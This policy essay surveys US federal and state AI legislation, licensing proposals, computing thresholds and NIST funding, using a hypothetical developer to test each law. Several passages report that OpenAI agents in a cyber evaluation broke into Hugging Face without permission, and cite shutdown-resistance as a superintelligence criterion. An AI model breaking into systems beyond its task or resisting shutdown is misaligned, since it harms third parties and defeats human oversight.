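The bill would have required companies operating "high-impact" systems to report to the Commerce Secretary before deployment and every year afterwards. These were systems that developers built to make decisions about housing, jobs, credit, education, healthcare or insurance. In preparing each report, the company "shall consider the best practices outlined in the most recent version" of the framework.

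The senators copied much of the framework into the bill's rules for "critical-impact" systems, meaning AI used in decisions about collecting people's biometric data without consent, running critical infrastructure, or criminal justice. A company would have had to assess the risks at least 30 days before making such a system public and describe how it was "mapping, measuring, and managing" them. Copying the framework prevents later changes by NIST from altering the law, but it also keeps the framework's gaps. For example, the assessment would have explained how the company decided how much risk management it needed "based on the organization's risk tolerance", but the bill didn't specify what tolerance was acceptable.

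Legislators who copy the framework into a bill can also edit the text they copy. NIST's list of trustworthy characteristics ends with "fair with harmful bias managed", and the 2023 bill included that phrase. The committee's rewrite, which the U.S. Congress published in 2024, replaced it with a requirement that the system protect constitutional rights and comply with federal law.

The bill's strongest provision would have required the Commerce Secretary to issue testing standards for critical-impact systems, with advice from a committee of up to 15 people from companies, universities and non-profit groups. NIST, as part of the Commerce Department, could have done the technical work, but the Secretary would have held the legal power. Each company would then have certified its own compliance, but could not have signed a certificate that it would have known, with reasonable care, was false or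 misleading.

This part of the law would have had no effect without a standard from the Secretary, who could not have enforced a testing requirement before issuing one. The bill allowed a year to prepare a plan, which had to come before any standard, and a standard normally could not take effect within 180 days of being issued. If the Secretary had used the full year, no standard would have been in force until about 18 months after enactment.

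A company that broke the law could have been fined up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For an intentional violation, the Secretary could have banned it from deploying a critical-impact system. But the Secretary could not have stopped a release on the basis of the company's risk assessment, and often would not have received the report on it until after the release. A company would have had 90 days after finishing the assessment to report on it, so if it finished 30 days before release, the report could have arrived 60 days after release.

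The bill would have done little about catastrophic risk from frontier models. Both classes depend on how people use a system, so Alder could have released its biology-capable model as a general chatbot without falling into either class. The phrase "critical-impact foundation model" appears once, undefined, in the list of things to assess, and the committee deleted it. The 2023 bill also defined a significant risk as "a combination of severe, high-intensity, high-probability, and long-duration risk of harm". An AI-assisted pandemic would be severe, but nobody claims that it is highly probable, so it would not have met this definition. The committee fixed this by letting either severe harm or a high probability of substantial harm count, but only for systems with the listed uses.

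Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, reported the amended *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* to the full Senate on December 18, 2024 (U.S. Senate, 2024). The bill lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

### State laws on everyday harms

Colorado went further than Congress when Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 on May 17, 2024. The law was meant to prevent discrimination by algorithms. It covered "high-risk" systems, those that make or substantially influence decisions about people's education, jobs, loans, housing, healthcare and similar matters.

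The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) cites the framework twice, with different effects. A company using a high-risk system needed a risk management programme, which "must be reasonable considering" the guidance in "the latest version" of the framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. The company's size and the sensitivity of its data also counted, so a small landlord could do less than a large bank. The second citation is a safe harbour. A company had a defence against the attorney general if it met two conditions:

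- it found and fixed the violation through user feedback, through red-teaming as NIST defines it, or through an internal review
- it otherwise complied with the latest version of the framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with another recognised framework at least as strict as the law

The first condition makes this a better safe harbour than most, because a company with an uncorrected violation could not use it, even if its paperwork was perfect. The second condition is harder to apply because NIST does not certify compliance. The company had to show that it complied, and nobody knows what evidence a court would have accepted.

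Colorado partly protected itself against changes at NIST by letting its attorney general designate other frameworks. If NIST had withdrawn its framework, companies would still have had a way to qualify for the defence. The state had less protection against the kind of rewrite the White House wanted, but the damage would probably have been limited because the legal duty to avoid discrimination came from Colorado's own statute.

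The law was largely irrelevant to catastrophic risk. It excluded chatbots that give people information and have a policy against harmful content, unless they were a substantial factor in one of the listed decisions. If a bank had used Alder's model to judge loan applications, Alder would have had duties concerning bias in lending.

Colorado's law never took effect. Legislators first postponed the start from February 1 to June 30, 2026. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026, with the US Justice Department's support. On May 14 Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which had passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6 (Luitel, 2026, *Clock is ticking on Colorado’s new AI rules*). The new law requires companies to tell people when an automated system has materially influenced an important decision about them, and to offer correction of errors and a human review. Jones Walker's *The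 Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists what Colorado dropped, including the risk management programme and the defence for following NIST. Although the statute "no longer rewards" such a programme, the firm advises companies to keep any they built.

The replacement applies from January 1, 2027, and a violation can carry a fine of up to $20,000, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026). The fines fall under the same consumer protection statute that the 2024 law relied on. They may not come soon, because a court order protects companies from enforcement for any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law. xAI has until 28 days after the attorney general adopts final rules to file that request.

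No company ever used the Colorado defence, so there is no evidence on whether it would have improved companies' conduct. Business groups called the required programmes and assessments burdensome and unworkable, even though the law accepted a framework that industry had welcomed in 2023.

Among laws in force, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, House Bill 149, cites the NIST framework most clearly. Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Among other things, it forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, encourage suicide or crime, or produce child sexual abuse material. A defendant escapes liability if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways, including an internal review, and "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised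 framework.

This is narrower than a general reward for following NIST. A company that complies with the profile but learns of the violation from the attorney general has not met the condition. Texas also gives companies 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue. After that, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed, $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not, and up to $40,000 a day for one that continues.

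The Texas law treats frontier developers like any other developer. A frontier developer that wanted the defence would have a reason to read the profile's 31 actions on weapons. But the prohibitions depend on intent, so if Alder's model helped someone make a pathogen and Alder had never aimed to encourage that, the main ban would not apply and Alder would not need the defence.

### State laws on catastrophic risk

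National Law Review's *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026) identifies a separate group of state laws on catastrophic risk that apply to the few developers of the most advanced models. California first attempted such a law with Senate Bill 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train, along with some modified versions. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing or enabling mass casualties or comparable disasters.

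As introduced by Senator Scott Wiener in February 2024, the bill required developers to "implement all covered guidance", which included applicable guidance from NIST. This was in effect a latest-version law on a very large scale, because NIST could have added binding duties by publishing a document. Under the final bill, a developer "shall consider industry best practices and applicable guidance" from the federal AI testing centre, NIST and other bodies, so for NIST guidance the legislature had moved from nearly the strongest method to the weakest.

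The final bill still had considerable force because its duty of reasonable care did not depend on NIST. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have imposed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". His objection did not concern the bill's reference to NIST.

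Exactly a year later he signed Senate Bill 53, also by Wiener, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to models above the same computing threshold, and its main duties fall on developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must write, publish and follow a safety plan, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework". The plan must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

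This is a duty to explain, so Alder could meet it by writing that it uses NIST's misuse guidance to plan its biology tests and ignores the rest. The law does not name NIST, and guidance like the framework may not count as a "national standard". One advantage of the loose wording is that the duty would survive if NIST rewrote or withdrew everything it has published on AI.

SB 53 also requires the developer to describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer still chooses them, as under NIST's framework, but it has to publish them and keep to them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, so the penalty is probably a weaker motive than the publicity of a lawsuit.

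Under one provision, California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports of serious safety incidents, may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent reporting standards. Developers can then comply with that document instead. If it no longer meets the law's conditions, the office must revoke the designation. The office therefore checks the outside text before and after it gains legal effect, which largely answers the objection to the latest-version method.

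New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was stricter when the legislature first passed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments of March 2026 brought it close to California's law. It applies to developers above the same revenue threshold and refers to national standards, international standards and industry best practices in almost the same words. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, a tenth of the amounts in the original bill. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so as of December 2026 there is no record of compliance with its main duties. It also sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services with power to make rules, so New York can be more specific later.

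Illinois joined this group in July 2026 with a law that requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and, from 2028, undergo independent audits.

| Law | Words that refer to NIST or national standards | Frontier developers | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thune-Klobuchar bill, federal | "shall consider the best practices outlined in the most recent version" of the framework | Only for listed uses | $300,000 or twice the transaction; a ban if intentional | Lapsed in January 2025 |
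| Colorado SB 24-205 | Programme "must be reasonable considering" the framework's "latest version" | Only for listed decisions | $20,000 per violation | Replaced before it took effect |
| Texas HB 149 | "substantially complies with the most recent version" of the profile | Same as other developers | $200,000 per violation, or $40,000 a day | In force |
| California SB 1047 | "shall consider industry best practices and applicable guidance" from NIST and others | Yes | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Vetoed in September 2024 |
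| California SB 53 | "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" | Yes | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Nearly the same as SB 53 | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

The laws that name the framework or its profile deal with everyday harms such as biased hiring, while those on catastrophic risk refer only to guidance or standards in general. This is most likely because the framework contains much more that legislators can use on biased hiring than on a pandemic.

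The split also means that the 2023 idea of basing frontier duties on the framework hardly appears in state law. California and New York rely mostly on plans that developers write themselves. NIST's work matters there only if developers choose to use it, much as before the laws passed.

### Pressure from Washington

Federal action could still displace some of these laws. An executive order of December 2025 criticised state laws on algorithmic discrimination, and the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may override even Colorado's narrower replacement, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, But The FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026). In the House, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a frontier AI safety bill, so that it would override only state AI laws that are less strict. Her Republican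 co-author has not agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). If that version passed, the outcome for California and New York would depend on whether a court found their laws less strict than the federal one.

Several other proposals would give NIST new work instead of citing what it has already written. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act, which would create a NIST-led process to test and verify models. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, would direct NIST to develop and maintain standards for organisations that use AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves.

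Two House members introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act on October 22, 2026. It would have NIST and industry write voluntary standards against distillation attacks, in which outsiders extract an advanced model's abilities. NIST would have to publish the standards within a year of establishing them, but as MeriTalk pointed out, the bill sets no separate deadline for developing them.

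## Adding licences and mandatory review for the most capable models

California's law on frontier models requires a developer like Alder to publish a safety plan and keep to it, but Alder still decides whether its model is safe enough to release. Under a licensing system, it would need the government's permission first. In 2023 Microsoft, a group of AI policy researchers, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley each proposed licences for the most capable models. Licences would have added to standards such as NIST's framework, which would have covered routine risk management. Congress passed none of these proposals, but in November 2026 two House members introduced a bill that comes close to them.

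### The parts of a licence

Medicines are a familiar example. An American licensing scheme for drugs has these parts:

- Trigger: the fact that brings a company into the scheme. Here it is the wish to sell a new drug.
- Conditions: what the company has to do to get and keep permission. The drug maker has to run trials showing that the drug is safe and effective.
- Examiner: the body that checks. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the trial results.
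- Power to refuse or revoke: the FDA can turn the drug down, or withdraw its approval later.

A scheme without the last part is only a duty to report, because the company can go ahead whatever the examiner finds.

A licence could settle how much risk is acceptable, which NIST left open. An examiner would apply one limit to every firm. If the limit were 5 added deaths a year, neither Alder nor Birch could release its model, because each model would add 20. The examiner would also see every application, so it could consider the combined risk from several models. But someone would still have to choose the limit, and none of the 2023 proposals did.

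### Microsoft's licences for models and datacentres

Microsoft's May 2023 plan listed the framework first and licences third. It divided AI into layers and proposed different rules for each. Existing law would govern applications, so a bank using AI to approve mortgages would still have to obey the ban on discrimination. Microsoft wanted new laws for the most capable models and for the datacentres that train and run them.

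For the trigger, Microsoft suggested starting with the amount of computing power used in training and moving "in short order" to a test of capabilities. Its conditions for a licence were more specific than anything in the framework:

- the developer tells the regulator in advance about large training runs
- it assesses the model for dangerous or breakthrough capabilities
- internal and external experts test the model extensively before release, with several checkpoints along the way
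- the assessed risk determines how the developer may deploy the model
- monitoring continues after release

A new agency would carry out the reviews. Microsoft offered to help governments define both the threshold and the requirements. That makes sense given how few people in government had trained a large model, but it also means that a future licence holder would have helped set the requirements it had to meet.

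The plan is vaguest about refusal. It doesn't say what result would lead a developer to lose its licence, or how the agency would take one away. At the launch, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that "AI will require a license", GeekWire reported, but he described an agency that is "informed of the testing" and sets safety requirements, which is weaker than one that approves the results. The word "licence" probably implies a power to refuse. Sam Altman of OpenAI was plainer at the Senate hearing a week earlier, when he proposed an agency that could take a licence away.

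The more original proposal was to license datacentre operators as well. A frontier model needs thousands of specialised chips in one place, and a regulator can find a datacentre much more easily than a model file. The licences would set conditions on cybersecurity, physical security and possibly export controls. Operators might also report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run, so that the regulator could check whether the developer had a licence. AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids, would have to run in licensed datacentres, where the operator could shut them down if their own safeguards failed.

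Microsoft runs some of the world's largest datacentres, so it would have been both a licence holder and a supplier to other licence holders. However, it said that developers and infrastructure operators could qualify with their own facilities.

### The researchers' proposal

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), published in July 2023, made the fullest case for regulating frontier models. Its 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper argued that rules for particular sectors, such as medicine or finance, would miss some of the worst risks. A model can acquire a dangerous ability that its developer fails to notice, and users find ways around safeguards. Models also spread quickly: when Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, people posted the weights on several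 websites within a week.

They proposed three building blocks for regulation:

1. Standard-setting: experts from companies, universities and civil society develop safety standards, which could later become legal requirements.
2. Visibility: developers register and report to the regulator, and the law protects whistleblowers.
3. Compliance: the options run from voluntary certification, through a supervisory authority that can fine and publicly name offenders, to licences.

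NIST belongs in the first block, but the researchers mentioned its framework only in footnotes, once as an example of existing work on standards and once to support the point that risk depends on context. They judged that standards for the most advanced models were still "nascent", which is consistent with the framework's contents. A regulator licensing frontier models in July 2023 could have taken a list of good management practices from NIST, but would have needed to write the safety requirements itself.

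Anderljung and colleagues distinguished a licence to deploy a model from a licence to develop one. A deployment licence works like approval for a drug. Development licences are less common, but they found precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone flies them, and American laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, assess security risks and accept inspections. The reason to license development is that a thief can steal a model before its release, and staff and contractors use it before the public does. A developer might have to show that it could protect the model from theft, keep a register of safety incidents, and assess the risks before each new training run.

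The researchers also linked test results to decisions, which NIST's documents do not do. Their scheme has four outcomes.

| Assessed risk to public safety | Example | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers school biology questions | Release without extra limits |
| None found, but real uncertainty | An assistant that can digest the scientific literature but has no new insights | Release with close monitoring, perhaps for 12 months, and limits on who gets the weights |
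| Severe risk in some uses | An assistant that helps to design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Release with strong safeguards, such as checks on customers' identities |
| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reliably contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No release, and consider deleting the model |

Alder's model probably belongs in the third or fourth row, depending on how well its safeguards work. The table would not settle which, because it uses phrases like "sufficiently high confidence" where an examiner would need a number. Still, a developer whose model fell in the last row could not use its own high risk tolerance as a defence.

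"Frontier AI Regulation" left open which agency should be the examiner. As an example of revocation, it pointed to finance, where regulators can withdraw a bank's authorisation. The paper is known for advocating licensing, but it considered licences justified only for the highest-risk activities, when other approaches looked inadequate. It also warned that licensing the systems of 2023 could impose a burden out of proportion to their risks.

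### The Blumenthal-Hawley outline

On September 8, 2023, Senators Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced the one-page *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, which called for a licensing regime under an independent oversight body.

The senators' proposal would have required licences for developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. The high-risk category would have brought in many small firms with no connection to catastrophic risk. Because GPT-4 was already on sale, the senators were proposing to license the current generation of models, which Anderljung and colleagues had thought premature.

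To get a licence, a company would have to register information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The framework's four functions cover many of the same activities, so the oversight body could have used NIST's text to decide what a risk management programme should contain. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would be subject to strong conflict-of-interest rules. The outline also proposed letting people sue AI companies for harm.

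The senators gave no grounds on which the body would refuse or revoke a licence. Read literally, their proposal would have let a company qualify by having the four programmes, whatever its tests found. A bill would have needed to add a safety standard. In September 2025, the two senators proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require testing at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations and fine developers that did not take part at least $1 million a day.

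### The arithmetic of a computing threshold

That figure of 10^26 has a long history in AI policy. Anderljung and colleagues used it as an example in 2023, and it later became the threshold in California's laws. It counts the arithmetic operations a developer's chips perform while training a model. The researchers estimated that this much computing would cost about $100 million or more, which means that one dollar bought about 10^18 operations:

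- 10^26 operations ÷ $100,000,000 = 10^18 operations per dollar

The time required is also easy to work out. Suppose each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second. With 25,000 of these chips, the run would take about three months:

- 25,000 × 5 × 10^14 = 1.25 × 10^19 operations a second
- 10^26 ÷ (1.25 × 10^19) = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days

A threshold based on computing power is objective, and a developer can work out before training whether a model will cross it. Computing power also correlates with how capable a model is. A developer that can spend $100 million on chips can probably afford legal advice.

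A fixed computing threshold becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with the same computing. Suppose better methods halve the operations needed for a given level of capability every year. A model that needed 10^26 operations in 2023 would need 5 × 10^25 in 2024, 2.5 × 10^25 in 2025 and 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026. A developer could then build it without a licence, using an eighth of the 10^26 threshold. If the price of computing had also halved over the three years, a training run that cost $100 million in 2023 would cost about $6 million in 2026.

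Meanwhile, the largest developers keep using more computing, so a fixed threshold eventually covers all their new models, including those that regulators have learned are harmless. The threshold therefore becomes both too narrow and too broad. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering it by a formula as models improve, much as laws adjust sums of money for inflation. In the example above, the formula would have to lower it to 1.25 × 10^25 by 2026. That would keep the dangerous models covered, but it would also cover every company with $6 million to spend, and a licensing agency that expected a handful of applicants could face hundreds.

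Developers can also stay under the threshold by splitting the training. If one company openly releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another trains it further with 2 × 10^25, the final model has used 1.1 × 10^26, though neither company crossed the threshold alone. To address this, the researchers proposed some minimal requirements on the open release of models trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold.

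A trigger based directly on capability avoids most of these problems, which is why Microsoft wanted to move to one. But nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists, so a capability trigger cannot easily control training, and the developer may have to run dangerous tests to find out whether it needs permission to run them. It is probably best to combine a computing threshold for notification before training with a capability test for deciding on release.

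The White House based its threshold on capability in the June 2026 executive order that set up the voluntary federal testing arrangement. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, three agencies, including NIST, were to build a classified benchmark, and the National Security Agency (NSA) would set the threshold. Secrecy makes the benchmark harder for developers to game, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is in the right place. According to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), the threshold concerns hacking ability, so a model like Alder's, which was excellent at biology and mediocre at hacking, could fall outside it.

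### Objections to licensing in 2023

Critics worried first about competition. When Microsoft published its plan, GeekWire pointed out that licences would create barriers that could protect established companies from new rivals. Microsoft had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, which few competitors could match. It is also reasonable to be suspicious of companies that call for licensing when they are the most likely to get licences.

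The usual reply to critics was that licences would apply only to a few models that were already very expensive. Anderljung and colleagues wanted clear exemptions for models below the threshold, government help for smaller developers, and powers to act against companies that abused a dominant position. The reply is strong for models that cost $100 million to train. If a licence costs $5 million in staff and testing, it adds 5% to the cost of such a run. But if the threshold has to be lowered to cover a $6 million run, the same licence adds about 80%, and the critics would have a much better case. The strength of the reply therefore depends largely on whether dangerous models stay expensive, which the paper listed among its main uncertainties.

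Licensing on Microsoft's terms would amount to a ban on open release of the most capable models. A company that lets anyone download its model cannot monitor or withdraw it, check who its customers are, or control which datacentres people use to run it, so it could not meet several of Microsoft's conditions. Meta released Llama 2 in roughly this way in the same month that Anderljung and colleagues published their proposal, and many academics depended on open models for their research.

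The researchers accepted that open release can be an important public good, since it lowers costs and lets outsiders study large models. But they argued that the most capable models need more care because nobody can undo a release. They compared this to security researchers keeping a software flaw secret until the manufacturer has had time to fix it. The comparison holds only partly, because a software flaw usually gets a patch within months, while a developer may never find a way to make a dangerous model safe for open release. The delay would then be permanent, which is right if the danger is as serious as a pandemic but a serious loss if the examiner has overestimated it.

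The hardest objection to answer was that there was no agreed test for deciding which models to license. An aircraft inspector can check a wing against known loads, but in 2023 no examiner could say which score on a biology test made a model too dangerous to release. Anderljung and colleagues largely conceded this, writing that the field lacked a robust set of evaluations, that premature rules could make bad methods permanent, and that governments should invest in standards before using their strongest powers.

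The limits of the 2023 tests were a good reason not to refuse deployment licences based on their results, but a weaker reason to have no licences at all. Some licence conditions, such as protecting the weights from theft, reporting training runs and keeping an incident register, do not depend on measuring danger. An agency could have started with those and added a limit on risk when the tests improved. It would also have several years of experience with frontier models by now.

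Licensing also gives officials a lot of power. The researchers warned that companies could capture the regulator, since most of the experts work for the companies, and that politicians could use the power against their opponents. In 2023 this second concern was mostly theoretical. Since then, the Pentagon has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over the company's safeguards. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised the same concern about the June 2026 order, even though it is voluntary. Any licensing bill should include an independent examiner, published criteria and a right of appeal to a court, which would reduce the danger.

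### The American AI Security Act

The voluntary arrangement may already work somewhat like a licence. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, called it a "de facto" licensing system in October. An early draft of the June order would have made review compulsory. A later draft asked for 90 days of access, but President Trump settled on 30. If developers expect trouble with the government for declining a voluntary review, it can have much of the effect of a licence, but without giving them published conditions or a formal decision to challenge.

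Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, want to make review compulsory. Gottheimer announced the American AI Security Act on September 18, 2026, and the two introduced it on November 10. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* quoted Gottheimer as saying the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation".

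According to MeriTalk, the bill would require a licence to release a covered model or to deploy one after substantial modifications. The Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. To get a licence, a developer would have to give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would review the model for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The review would last 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension.

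The NSA's power to refuse deployment is indirect. Deployment would generally depend on the developer carrying out the NSA's recommendations, so the NSA could presumably delay a release by recommending safeguards that take months to build. But if the government does not finish the review in time, the developer may release the model.

American drug law once had a similar rule. Under the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, and in 1962 Congress changed the law to require the FDA's explicit approval.

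The 60-day deadline protects developers from an agency that never answers, and two months is a long time in AI. But a model is approved by default if an understaffed examiner misses the deadline, so developers benefit from submitting models when the NSA is busy. Sixty days is also short for a laboratory study of whether a model helps novices with dangerous biology. A better rule might keep the deadline for ordinary models but let the government ask a court for more time when early tests are alarming.

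The bill's review before release would also come too late to prevent harm that happens while a company is still testing its model. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The research organisation METR traced the attack to agents taking part in a cyber evaluation ("Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", August 2026). A development licence could cover such harm if it set conditions on how developers contain their models during tests.

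### Emergency powers and bans in other 2026 proposals

The Hugging Face attack changed what members of Congress asked for. In early June, before the attack, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Large developers would publish safety frameworks and submit to auditors overseen by the Commerce Department, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). They would also report critical safety incidents. The draft would give the federal AI testing centre a permanent legal basis and authorise $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported. In return, it would block state laws on AI model development for three years. The centre would write voluntary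 guidelines and evaluate models, but developers could release models without its permission.

On July 23, lawmakers from both parties introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the OpenAI hack (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). By the autumn, several proposals went further than licensing. Crowell & Moring described the main ones in November.

| Proposal | Main backers | Power or ban | When it applies |
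|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte | The Commerce Secretary may suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use | An "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Rep. Ted Lieu (Democrat, California) | The Homeland Security Secretary may order a shutdown, and developers must keep the technical ability to carry it out | Certain catastrophic incidents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Bernie Sanders (independent, Vermont), Rep. Greg Casar (Democrat, Texas) | A ban on releasing superintelligence and a pause in advanced development | The pause lasts until a federal agency exists to protect the public |
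| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Rep. Ro Khanna (Democrat, California) | A ban on models that can improve themselves, with criminal penalties for some company employees | Until a set of federal safeguards is in place |

The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act put the burden of proof on the government, whereas a licence puts it on the developer. Suppose Alder cannot tell whether its model raises the yearly chance of a pandemic to 3 in 100,000 or to 10 in 100,000. Under a licence, Alder has to satisfy the examiner, so this uncertainty counts against release. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary has to find an imminent catastrophic risk, so the same uncertainty lets Alder go ahead. An emergency power burdens careful developers much less, but it suits dangers that are already visible, such as a model attacking computer networks, better than slow risks, such as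 help with a pathogen. The FRONTIER Act also has the advantage over the American AI Security Act of covering models a company uses only internally.

Accounts of the Kill Switch Act differ on when the government could order a shutdown. Crowell & Moring wrote that it could do so when systems cause certain catastrophic incidents, while Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* described a power over systems "deemed capable" of catastrophic harm. The second version would let officials act before anyone was hurt and give them much more discretion.

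The Sanders-Casar bill defines superintelligence by abilities, such as speeding up AI research, breaking into secured systems, or continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. This avoids the need to count operations but makes the trigger problem worse in another way. AI already speeds up AI research to some extent, and OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face without permission. Depending on how many criteria a system has to meet, the ban might cover models that companies already sell.

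Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework for AI risks that Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* called "catastrophic". It would require developers to promptly report loss of control over agents, dangerous hacking abilities and failures of critical safeguards, which resembles the reporting requirements in the 2023 researchers' proposal. Trahan's reworked FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit requirements for companies whose AI helps build its successors, as Lau and colleagues reported on December 1.

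None of these bills had become law by then. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027, and more than half of voters in one exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. But President Trump has ruled out mandatory licensing in his own order. If he vetoed a licensing bill and every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even with every Democrat in favour, the bill's supporters would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

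## Giving NIST the means to measure dangerous capabilities

Licences, emergency powers and the framework itself work only if someone can tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. Yet NIST had admitted in the framework that there was no agreed way to measure many AI risks. In April 2023 Anthropic proposed that Congress fund better measurement before doing anything more ambitious.

### Anthropic's proposal of April 2023

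Anthropic's *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023) recommended adding 22 posts to NIST's AI programmes and raising their funding by $15 million over the fiscal 2023 level. NIST had already requested $5 million of that increase and roughly 11 of the posts, so Anthropic wanted Congress to exceed the agency's request by $10 million and about 11 posts. The funding was small for the industry, where a single large training run could cost $100 million, but 22 posts would have doubled NIST's AI staff.

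Anthropic reviewed NIST's past budgets and found that Congress last met the agency's AI requests in full for fiscal 2020. After that, staffing levelled off and Congress met the requests only in part. NIST asked for an increase of $25 million for fiscal 2021 but only $5 million for fiscal 2024, the first budget after ChatGPT's release. The figures are approximate because NIST combined AI with other programmes in some years.

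The money would have paid for seven kinds of work:

- cataloguing the tests that companies and universities already use
- checking whether those tests are scientifically valid
- designing new tests where the old ones fall short
- writing standards for finding weaknesses in open-ended systems
- writing standards for what developers disclose
- working with allies on international standards
- updating the framework

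Anthropic also wanted NIST to build a voluntary testbed for language models, where developers could find risks before release and compare their systems with the best available. It based the idea on NIST's long-running test of face recognition. Developers send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers have never seen and publishes each product's error rates. In December 2019 NIST reported on 189 algorithms from 99 developers. Many wrongly matched photographs of two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the people were Asian or African American as when they were white. No law required the test, but police forces and airports could use the results when choosing software.

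Face recognition is much easier to test than a language model's ability to help with a weapon. Two photographs either show the same person or they do not, so NIST can mark every answer right or wrong. For pandemic risk, testers can mark only substitutes for the real task, such as exam questions or harmless laboratory tasks.

In *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023), Anthropic gave two main reasons for putting measurement before regulation. A regulator cannot enforce a safety threshold without a way to tell whether a system meets it, and funding NIST was a "shovel ready" step that needed no new agency. The company did not regard measurement as a cure for every risk and wanted audits and legislation as well. Jack Clark, a co-founder, gave another reason in VentureBeat's *As AI risk grows, Anthropic calls for NIST funding boost*. He expected that without public money, industry alone would drive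 the work because it was paying for it.

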